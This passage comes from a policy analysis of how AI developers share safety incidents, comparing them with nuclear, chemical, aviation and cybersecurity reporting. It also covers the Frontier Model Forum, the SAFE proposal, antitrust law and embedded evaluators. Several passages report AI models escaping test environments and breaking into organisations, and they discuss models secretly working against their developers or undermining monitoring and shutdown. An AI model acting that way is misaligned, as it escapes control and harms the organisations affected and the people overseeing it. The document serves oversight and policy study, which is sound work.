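Members benefited from the programme whether or not they became cleaner. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had formed a self-regulatory institution. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members also received fewer planned government inspections, and possibly more lenient ones. Members may have earned some of this relief if accidents really fell. But a company that joined and changed nothing could receive it too, and the lighter inspections made it less likely that anyone would notice.

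### Aviation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes almost the opposite approach to INPO. It collects reports from aviation workers and protects them from punishment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, chose NASA to run the system because NASA has no power over airlines. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, call it the gold standard among voluntary systems not run by a regulator.

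NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA cannot use them to take action against anyone, with certain exceptions. A pilot therefore risks much less by admitting a mistake to NASA than by admitting it to the FAA. The FAA also involved the industry early in designing the system. Since 1975 the system has received more than 2 million reports, an average of over 40,000 a year, and Wei and Heim cite research showing that some of the information was not available elsewhere.

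The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) makes it less risky to disclose a mistake, rather than penalising silence. Its reports come from individuals, who do not lose customers when a competing airline learns from what they disclose. Its success is therefore weak evidence of whether competing companies would report their own failures. ASRS also does not replace compulsory reporting, and airlines must still tell the FAA about certain accidents and collisions.

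Two million reports don't show how safe flying is, because people choose what to report. Suppose that 1,000 near misses occur in one year and people report 10% of them. The next year there are 600, but people trust the system more and report 25%. The number of reports rises from 100 to 150 even though flying has become safer. Reports can reveal a hazard that nobody knew about, but their number can't by itself show how common the hazard is.

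To estimate how many incidents go unreported, researchers need some independent evidence. One study that Wei and Heim describe estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic employees supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. The 91% capture rate is probably higher than the rate for mistakes that only one pilot knows about, because a collision with a bird is a definite event that several people may notice. People may also choose which mistakes to admit. Wei and Heim report that a lack of confidentiality can change what kinds of incident people report, and that fear of identification persists even in anonymous systems.

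Copying the design of ASRS is not enough to make a reporting system succeed. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar confidential system for near misses on the railways, also run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective. The two systems were equally separate from the regulator, so that separation can't explain why aviation succeeded and the railways didn't. Wei and Heim blame the lack of support from the railway companies. Aviation also had collaborative relations between the regulator and the industry, and it ran some of its other reporting programmes in partnership with trade unions.

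The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot regulate anyone, and it lets outside parties take part in its investigations. Taking part also gives companies access to information about the incident, which makes them more willing to cooperate. Kolt and colleagues similarly propose sharing information only with AI developers that contribute some.

### Cybersecurity

Companies can warn each other about computer attacks through information sharing and analysis centres, which usually serve a single industry. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies legal protection when they share technical signs of an attack with one another or with the government. Such protection may well help, since fear of liability is among the reasons people and companies most often give for not reporting, according to Wei and Heim. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians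 said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court, though stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual behaviour.

Legal protection removes only one reason for silence. The model by Gordon and colleagues predicts that firms would hold back even without the threat of lawsuits. Testing that prediction would require counting how many members of a centre contribute and how many only receive. Total membership is not enough, because a centre with 500 members might have 20 that send warnings and 480 that only read them. Such a centre could still be useful, but it would depend entirely on the 20. Wei and Heim mention the centres as an example of successful sharing, but without data on who contributes, the example is weak evidence against free riding.

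The evidence about what the law can compel is better. Many US states require companies to notify the state's attorney general when criminals steal customers' data. Kesari found, according to Wei and Heim, that such requirements reduced consumers' complaints about identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because they deterred careless practices. Some states exempted encrypted data, so companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key that unlocked it. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

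This is one of the few results from the four industries that measures harm to outsiders instead of the number of reports or meetings. The state imposes the sanction and can apply it to every company the law covers, including those that belong to no industry group. But companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records of an incident, which leaves less to learn from. And by 2023, 22 federal agencies had introduced at least 45 separate requirements to report cyber incidents, some of them duplicates, which makes it harder to combine the information.

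### Where peer pressure is not the best explanation

Wei and Heim offer a way to check these comparisons against a wider group. They examine incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. They classify each reporting system by seven features:

- its goal, which may be to learn from incidents or to hold somebody responsible
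- who submits the reports and who receives them
- whether it covers safety, security or violations of rights
- whether it covers only actual harm or also near misses and underlying hazards
- whether reporting is voluntary or required by law
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does afterwards, such as sharing the information, carrying out an audit or taking regulatory action

They find that few systems combine learning with accountability, because people who expect a fine stop volunteering information. Industries that want both usually run separate systems, as aviation does with ASRS and compulsory accident reports. INPO is a partial exception. Its evaluations help plants improve, but it can also pass those evaluations to a regulator that can shut the plants down. Perhaps executives kept cooperating because INPO so rarely went to the regulator.

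The framework has no place for pressure from competitors, since it treats reporting as either voluntary or required by law. INPO falls somewhere between the two, because no regulator orders executives to attend its meetings but their colleagues insist on it. This may be a gap in the framework, or it may simply reflect how rarely competitors enforce reporting in the nine industries. The four cases differ in the same respect:

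| Case | Who could reach whom | What they shared | What happened to those who did not comply | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Executives of all US nuclear plants could reach one another | Private evaluations of plants | Criticism from peers, and in rare cases referral to the regulator | No comparison with non-members possible |
| Responsible Care | Members could reach members only | Management practices and advice | Informal pressure, but no expulsions in its first decade | Pollution no better or worse, accidents lower |
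| ASRS | Aviation staff could reach NASA, which could warn the industry | Reports without identifying details | Nothing | Number of reports and hazards discovered |
| State laws on data theft | Attorneys general could reach every company covered | Notices of stolen data | Possible legal action | Fewer complaints from consumers |

Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with well-developed reporting, so their nine cases can't show how often such systems succeed. Their selection would have excluded an industry whose companies tried to set up a reporting system and gave up. Their observation that the railway system failed is valuable partly because most of the other systems survived.

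In nuclear power, regulation probably mattered more than peer pressure. King and Lenox, following Rees, note that INPO dealt with fewer companies than Responsible Care did, and that regulation limited economic competition among them. A nuclear company that admitted a problem to its peers was therefore less likely to lose customers to them. The NRC also made it dangerous to ignore INPO. Executives' fear of embarrassment may have worked well only under those conditions.

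In chemicals, the improvement of the whole industry does not show that Responsible Care worked. Total emissions weighted by toxicity fell by nearly half over the period that King and Lenox studied, but non-members contributed to the fall as well. Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle. The law also came to require most of what the programme did. In 1988, 87% of the programme's requirements went beyond government rules, but by 2002 only 25% did, as Quality Digest reports.

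Public accidents make both of these cases harder to interpret. Three Mile Island and Bhopal gave companies a reason to form an association and also a reason to become more careful on their own, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the association's effect from that of the companies' own caution. In *Safety is not proprietary*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill took the view that both outside and inside pressure were necessary. It called for more effective government oversight but described the industry's commitment to changing its own safety culture as the most crucial element.

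Regulators have to write their rules carefully for the backstop to work. Medical device manufacturers submit an estimated 90% of the reports in the US government's main database of problems with medical products because the law requires it. Car manufacturers faced vaguer rules about which documents on safety defects they had to hand over, and Wei and Heim describe how some denied that defects existed or gave the regulator confusing answers. One insisted that a problem had nothing to do with safety and later recalled its cars because of it.

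## What AI developers share with one another, and through which channels

Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a US congressional committee that the Forum's six members, all large American companies, already have a private channel for safety information (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Unlike the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends evaluators into nuclear plants, the Forum by its own description only passes on what its members choose to share.

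### The agreement of March 2025

In the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum reported that every member had signed and that only members could take part. The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories:

| Category | The Forum's examples | Would it cover a model that gets out of a test? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data, other ways around a model's safeguards | Perhaps, on a generous reading |
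| Threats | Attackers who try to gain access to a model or manipulate it, and their methods | No, unless an outsider caused it |
| Capabilities of concern | Skills useful for weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, and "model autonomy" | Partly, as evidence of what the model can do |

None of the categories explicitly covers a developer losing control of its own model. When Claude models broke into three organisations during tests, nobody had jailbroken them or stolen access to them, and the immediate fault lay in the test environment. A member could report the models' autonomy but leave out the faulty set-up, which is the part rivals most need to check. The Forum's examples are not exhaustive, so a member that wants to share such an incident probably can, but members are not clearly expected to do so.

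The third category raises a different concern because the Forum's announcement includes sharing "capability advances", and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that learn one another's capabilities may cut safety to stay in the race. The danger depends on how much detail members give. A rival would learn much less about its position in the race from a warning that models in general can now help with a certain kind of attack than from the test scores of an unreleased model.

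In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported on the first year. Members had shared information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to prepare guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. It said the information had supported members' efforts to make their models safer.

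This is the Forum's assessment of its own work. The update doesn't give the number of warnings, each member's share of them, or how quickly they arrived. It mentions no case of a member refusing to share, and no penalty for refusing. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether members are cooperating or free riding, as with the cybersecurity sharing centres.

### Whom each channel reaches

How many developers a warning can reach depends on which developers are counted. The table below lists twelve: the six members, xAI, the French company Mistral AI and four Chinese developers.

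| Developer | Forum agreement | Forum's planned pilot with non-members | Shared AI Findings Exchange (proposed) | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Already a member | If it joins | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Already a member | If it joins | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Already a member | If it joins | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Already a member | If it joins | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Already a member | If it joins | Yes |
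| OpenAI | Yes | Already a member | If it joins | Yes |
| xAI | No | Possible | If it joins | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | Possible | If it joins | Yes |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | No | Unlikely | If they join | Yes |

A member that shares something through the Forum reaches 5 of its 11 rivals, or 45%. Twelve developers have 132 possible one-way links between them, and the Forum provides 30, or 23%. Without the Chinese companies, the figures rise to 71% of rivals and 54% of links. These figures weight every developer equally, so they understate the Forum's reach if its six members' models pose most of the risk.

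The Forum said in February that it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models, which it didn't name. If xAI and Mistral AI joined, the number of links would rise from 30 to 56, because each newcomer could exchange warnings with all six members and the other newcomer. The Chinese companies are unlikely candidates, since Meserole treats foreign rivals' copying of American models as a threat the industry has to address, and asks which information export control law allows companies to share.

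Governments might pass on some of the information that developers don't share with one another directly. Meserole says that many developers have voluntary channels to the US government, but a warning that OpenAI gives to an agency reaches xAI only if the agency passes it on. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House announced "Gold Eagle" that month, a clearinghouse for coordination on cybersecurity problems that AI has discovered. A clearinghouse of this kind could help companies fix software flaws that a model has found, but it is less obviously a place to report that a developer's own safeguards failed.

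### Why warnings about copying are easier to share

Developers have a stronger reason to cooperate in preventing their models from being copied. In distillation, a company trains a "student" model on the answers of a more powerful "teacher". This is often legitimate, but a rival can also do it on a large scale and against the terms of service. Meserole warns that such copying transfers the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards, and cites documents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each issued on the subject in February 2026. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) cites public reports of Chinese actors using tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to extract millions of interactions from American systems.

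A company that warns its rivals about such accounts is the victim, so it has no mistake to admit. It also gains directly when rivals block the same accounts, because a cheap copy of any company's model competes with its own. In the earlier six-company example, a company gained 10 and lost 10 by telling all five rivals about an incident, so it broke even. Suppose the company also gains 2 for each rival that acts on a warning about copying, but loses only 1 in total by sending it. Telling one rival then leaves a net gain of 1, and telling all five leaves a net gain of 9.

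So even an excellent record against copying would be little evidence of whether the Forum's members admit their own failures. The same caution applies less strongly to jailbreaks, because the blame falls partly on whoever used them and the same trick often works on several companies' models. A jailbreak is still embarrassing, but an escape from a badly configured test embarrasses only one company.

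### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft proposal for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which deals more directly with failures of this kind. *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (Linux Foundation, 2026) names contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat as the drafters. None of the five companies belongs to the Forum. They mostly supply software, security or chips to companies that use AI, and Hugging Face had been the target of OpenAI's models a few weeks earlier, so they have more to gain from disclosure than the developers who would have to disclose.

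Under the proposal, organisations would report incidents and near misses in confidence. The Exchange would make sure those affected learn of them, look for failures that recur across companies, and publish recommendations and reusable tests. Its reviews would cover the model, the tools it used, the environment it ran in, the monitoring and the people in charge. A test environment wrongly connected to the internet would therefore fall within its scope.

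*Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (Axios, 2026) reports that participants would have to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records of what went wrong. They would also have fixed deadlines, including 72 hours for notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Customers notified of a serious incident could tell others, so a developer that reports the incident to the Exchange in confidence can't count on it staying confidential.

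The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model and stresses learning over blame or enforcement. But the aviation system depends on a promise by the regulator, and the Exchange has no regulator. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* objects that the Exchange would ask companies for prompts, records of each tool the AI system used, credentials and human interventions without offering the legal protection that pilots have. TinyFish is a minor source, but the objection follows from the design. A private alliance cannot stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its records, and more complete records are more useful to someone suing the company.

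Removing names from incident reports hides the source less well in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have filed a report about misreading an altimeter, but perhaps a dozen companies could have written one about a very capable unreleased model in a cybersecurity test, and their rivals may be able to guess which company it was.

The proposal also has to attract the companies that train the most advanced models. If they stay out, the Exchange will learn of their failures only from customers and victims, who may not notice them.

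### Publication and what companies keep back

Publication reaches all twelve developers, including the six outside the Forum, and requires no agreement. It can also work faster than private channels. Anthropic says OpenAI's public disclosure in July 2026 led it to search its own records, even though both companies are members of the Forum.

Critics argue that developers publish too little of what they learn about safety. The Linux Foundation says that organisations often investigate AI security incidents internally and that the operational knowledge stays inside the company. It gave no figures and was promoting a remedy, but its claim is consistent with the prediction by Gordon and colleagues that firms will withhold information.

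The Forum plans to share some tools and resources with the wider safety community but not the public. It considers them too sensitive for public release because they carry "information hazards", meaning that accurate information could help someone do harm. For example, a collection of working jailbreaks posted on the web would reach attackers as well as every developer that needed to repair its safeguards. Meserole adds that channels should focus on information people can act on, so that important signals are not lost in a growing volume of technical detail.

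This is a good reason to withhold attack methods, but a much weaker one to withhold the fact that a test environment had an open connection, or a technique for noticing when a model tries to escape from the environment. A company might keep such a technique to itself because customers will pay for safer models, which is an understandable commercial motive but doesn't make the technique dangerous to share. Outsiders can't distinguish the two motives unless they know whether the company tells its rivals in private. A developer worried only about the information reaching the wrong hands should still be willing to share it through the Forum, whereas one protecting an advantage would keep it from rivals above all. Figures on what members share, broken down by subject, would therefore help settle the argument even if the contents stayed secret.

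Developers can also share a finding privately before publishing it. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described how it had alerted researchers at other member companies to findings that a member was publishing, such as jailbreaks that Anthropic had discovered. If the alert comes before publication, members can fix their models before attackers read about the weakness. Developers outside the Forum learn of it only when attackers do, which puts them at a disadvantage relative to members.

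### The antitrust dispute

Developers sometimes cite competition (antitrust) law as a reason for caution. The main US statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure compliance. Its members have exchanged information since 2025, so the law has evidently not prevented all sharing. Meserole nevertheless asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share, especially about distillation.

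The closest precedent is a policy statement on cybersecurity that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2014. An analysis on Mondaq says the agencies considered properly designed sharing of threat information unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant technical facts, such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, not prices, costs, customers or business plans. Incident reports and model vulnerabilities resemble those technical facts, but an agreement about when to release a model is closer to the business information, and the statement may not settle whether such an agreement is lawful.

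In September 2026 current and former officials doubted that AI companies needed an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies might use both to keep newcomers out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, thought existing laws were sufficient. Stanley Woodward, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited developers with a concrete concern to come and discuss it. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Their agreement is more persuasive because they disagree about much else.

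Much of the suspicion concerned a coordinated slowdown, which is a far larger request than permission to exchange incident reports. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for slowing development together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such a pact as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing statutes protect it only in part. By November, Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) had reported a lawsuit alleging such coordination.

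Private suits matter because official guidance doesn't bind a competitor or customer who sues. It describes what the agencies intend to prosecute, though a court may find it persuasive. Supporters of legislation start from this uncertainty. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, favour a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Evan Miller, a practising lawyer, thinks companies have more room under existing law than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

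### The Banks–Schiff bill

In July 2026, U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which would exempt two activities from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information or assistance about listed AI security risks, and they could agree to delay or limit a model if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction.

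The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese copying, but the risks it lists also include the potential for an AI system to substantially reduce its developer's ability to monitor, contain or shut it down. This covers loss of control more plainly than the Forum's agreement does, and because it refers to potential, it seems to cover near misses too.

| What developers might do together | Position under the 2014 approach | Position under the bill |
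|---|---|---|
| Exchange technical signs of an attack | Unlikely to raise concerns | Exempt if it concerns a listed risk |
| Exchange reports of their models' failures | Similar to cybersecurity sharing | Exempt if it concerns a listed risk |
| Agree to delay a model | Unsettled | Exempt after written notice |
| Exchange prices or costs | Outside the statement | No protection under the sharing clause |
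| Boycott another developer | Outside the statement | No protection under the sharing clause |

A company that relies on the bill's protection in court must prove that it acted in good faith and that purposes other than security played no more than an insubstantial part. The bill doesn't require anyone to share information, and it doesn't shield companies from bad press or lawsuits by injured outsiders. One supporter, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that companies would at least lose their excuse for staying silent. That may be the bill's most useful effect if antitrust law was never the main obstacle to sharing.

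Its sponsors also tried to pass the antitrust exemption as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always enacts. In June Representative Latta offered a similar text in the House (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 1 December lawmakers were still arguing about what else to attach to the final version. The exemption had not yet become law, and it was uncertain whether the final bill would include it. Any bill that has not passed lapses when a new Congress takes over in January 2027.

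### Why a joint refusal to deal is riskier

Suppose five developers learn that a sixth has hidden a serious incident. If they share only the technical facts, each can repair its own systems and decide independently whether to keep doing business with the sixth. But if they agree not to sell it computing power or access to their models, they take away its alternatives, and they stand to win its customers. A court would then have to decide whether they were protecting the public or removing a competitor. The advice on Mondaq is therefore to define a collaboration narrowly, keep decisions independent and consider whom the arrangement might exclude.

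This restricts punishment in a way that is mostly missing from the models. Suppose that hiding the incident saves the sixth company 20, that it loses 6 each time another company refuses to deal with it, and that each of the other five, deciding alone, would refuse half the time. Its expected loss is 15, so it is better off hiding the incident. If the five could commit to refusing together, it would lose 30 and be better off not hiding it. An agreement would also keep each of the five from leaving the punishment to the others, and it is the usual remedy for this second-order free riding. Competition law makes such an agreement dangerous for rivals, but an authority could impose the same loss without raising the same suspicion about its motives.

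Kolt and colleagues propose sharing only with developers that contribute. Even this milder penalty may look like an attempt to hold back a smaller developer if the largest companies run the scheme and exclude it. Some smaller technology companies already question whether antitrust relief would strengthen the largest ones, PYMNTS reports.

The Banks–Schiff bill could widen the gap between what developers know about one another and what they can do about it. A company that receives information under the exemption keeps its protection only if it uses the information for security purposes and has controls that limit other uses. A developer that learned of a rival's carelessness this way could fix its own models, but it would risk losing the exemption if it told the rival's customers. This restriction makes it safer for developers to admit failures to competitors, but it also removes one of the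 few sanctions those competitors have.

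## Reviews of AI models by rival developers and outside evaluators

A company that writes its own incident report decides what goes into it. An outside reviewer may find failures that the company missed or would rather not disclose, but needs the company to grant access. OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed each other's models in 2025, and both have since agreed to admit specialists from independent organisations. The two companies and Google also plan a standards body that could organise such reviews.

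### The exercise of 2025

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

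All six models were already available to customers, and the testers reached them through public APIs, which let outside software send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safety filters, which would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI could read Claude's written reasoning and quoted it in its report, but Anthropic had to leave out any test that relied on a model's private reasoning.

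Anthropic had one version of Claude play the users in simulated situations and another score the results. It averaged the scores over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best models on most tests. Every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

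OpenAI found that both Claude models matched o3's perfect score at keeping a password secret, but were easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On questions meant to expose invented answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time.

Both companies warned against using these results for precise comparisons, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Still, the exercise shows that two direct competitors can agree to publish unflattering findings about each other. But the companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, so outsiders can't tell whether either of them softened its report.

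It is less clear that the exercise changed the models. OpenAI said that Anthropic's criticisms largely matched its existing research priorities, and pointed to improvements in GPT-5, launched in early August, some of which it credited to a new training technique. It also called for standard testing tools to make future exercises easier. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its own models and improved its tests, some of which it was releasing for other developers to use. Those tests may be the most useful result for companies that did not take part.

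### When the other company ignores a finding

Suppose Anthropic had found a dangerous flaw in GPT-4.1 and OpenAI had done nothing about it. Anthropic could have published the finding, complained to an authority or refused to take part in another exercise. It couldn't have delayed the model's release, because the model was already on sale, and refusing another exercise would have deprived both companies of information.

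OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than outside reviewers. It twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and met no resistance, according to testimony in Not For Private Gain's *sept 2026 update* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement internal safety processes but can't replace them.

A rival's warning may still have an effect through the courts. Elon Musk said a company's liability would be "enormous" if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*). Injured customers could use the reviewer's written warning as evidence, so the reviewer would need no enforcement power of its own.

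But the prospect of higher damages for ignoring a warning also discourages companies from inviting a review. For example, a flaw might have a 2% chance of causing an accident, and a court might award damages of 100 if the company hadn't known about the flaw and 600 if it had ignored a warning. A review that finds the flaw then raises the expected damages from 2 to 12 if the company doesn't repair it. If the repair costs 8, the company will make it, but without the review it would have faced only 2 in expected damages. It therefore has a reason to keep reviewers out, unless every developer has to accept them.

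### The proposed agreement on mutual testing

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a more formal arrangement. According to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and each promised not to keep the other's data.

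There is no report that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the cross-testing deal. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) and Mint described the negotiations as still under way. Ehsan wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Although it relies on another outlet's summary, Ehsan's account fits the original report better, since that report's headline used the past tense and its text placed the talks before the incidents of 2026. The deal had probably lapsed by the time the public heard of it.

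The promise not to keep data addresses the fear that a rival would use the tests for distillation, but it might have weakened the review. If the promise covered records of the tests, a reviewer would have had little evidence for a finding that the other company denied.

### What a test of commercial models misses

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers will use their most advanced systems internally before selling them. A rival that tests only commercial models won't see those systems, how the developer trains and monitors its models, or what managers do when an employee reports a problem.

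Such a test would have missed the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, because they happened during the companies' own cybersecurity tests. A rival could have queried the commercial versions of Claude for months without discovering that Anthropic's test environment was connected to the internet.

Outside specialists already had some access to unreleased models. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. But these tests were often short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that the nonprofit METR had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5. The British government's AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch, which left little time to fix any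 problems it might find.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access" at Anthropic, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. Independent assessors with such continuing access are called embedded evaluators.

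OpenAI had already tried a limited version. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They used OpenAI's devices and had an escort on site. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers weren't free to reveal that it had done so. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers hadn't verified the fixes.

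Control over publication remained in dispute after the pledges. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text.

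Anthropic's October agreement with METR goes further than OpenAI's pilot. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic's staff may share almost anything with them except user data, legal matters and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't forbid publication, but it can ask METR to redact information in narrow categories set in advance.

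Anthropic's arrangement with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, raises more doubts about independence. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Evaluators argue in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

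Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism, because it needs the company's permission to return. METR and Redwood also investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They stood by their findings but told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. An evaluator that publishes harsh criticism may lose its own access and make other developers less willing to admit any evaluator, much as a punisher in the public goods game gives up some of its own payoff to penalize others.

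The companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators from being embedded at one company while working at another. This would protect trade secrets but remove an obvious way to share safety lessons. For example, an evaluator who had seen a faulty test environment at OpenAI would know to look for the same fault at Anthropic. Organisations such as METR, which works with both companies, could pass on a general warning instead, if their confidentiality agreements allow it.

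### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months |
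| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | One training run, though METR sets its own priorities within it |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's safety tests after training | Six weeks, and no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

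Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can use training data, code and intermediate versions of models, but only for agreed models, periods and questions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

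An OpenAI employee might tell Apollo that a team skipped a safety test. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing, but they might not know what it concerned.

Critics said the agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has a say over much of what the assessors investigate and, in many cases, over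 who is on their teams. thezvi noted that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, but still considered the assessments worthwhile.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Transluce, for instance, plans a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model, a topic closer to internal practice than anything in its first assessment.

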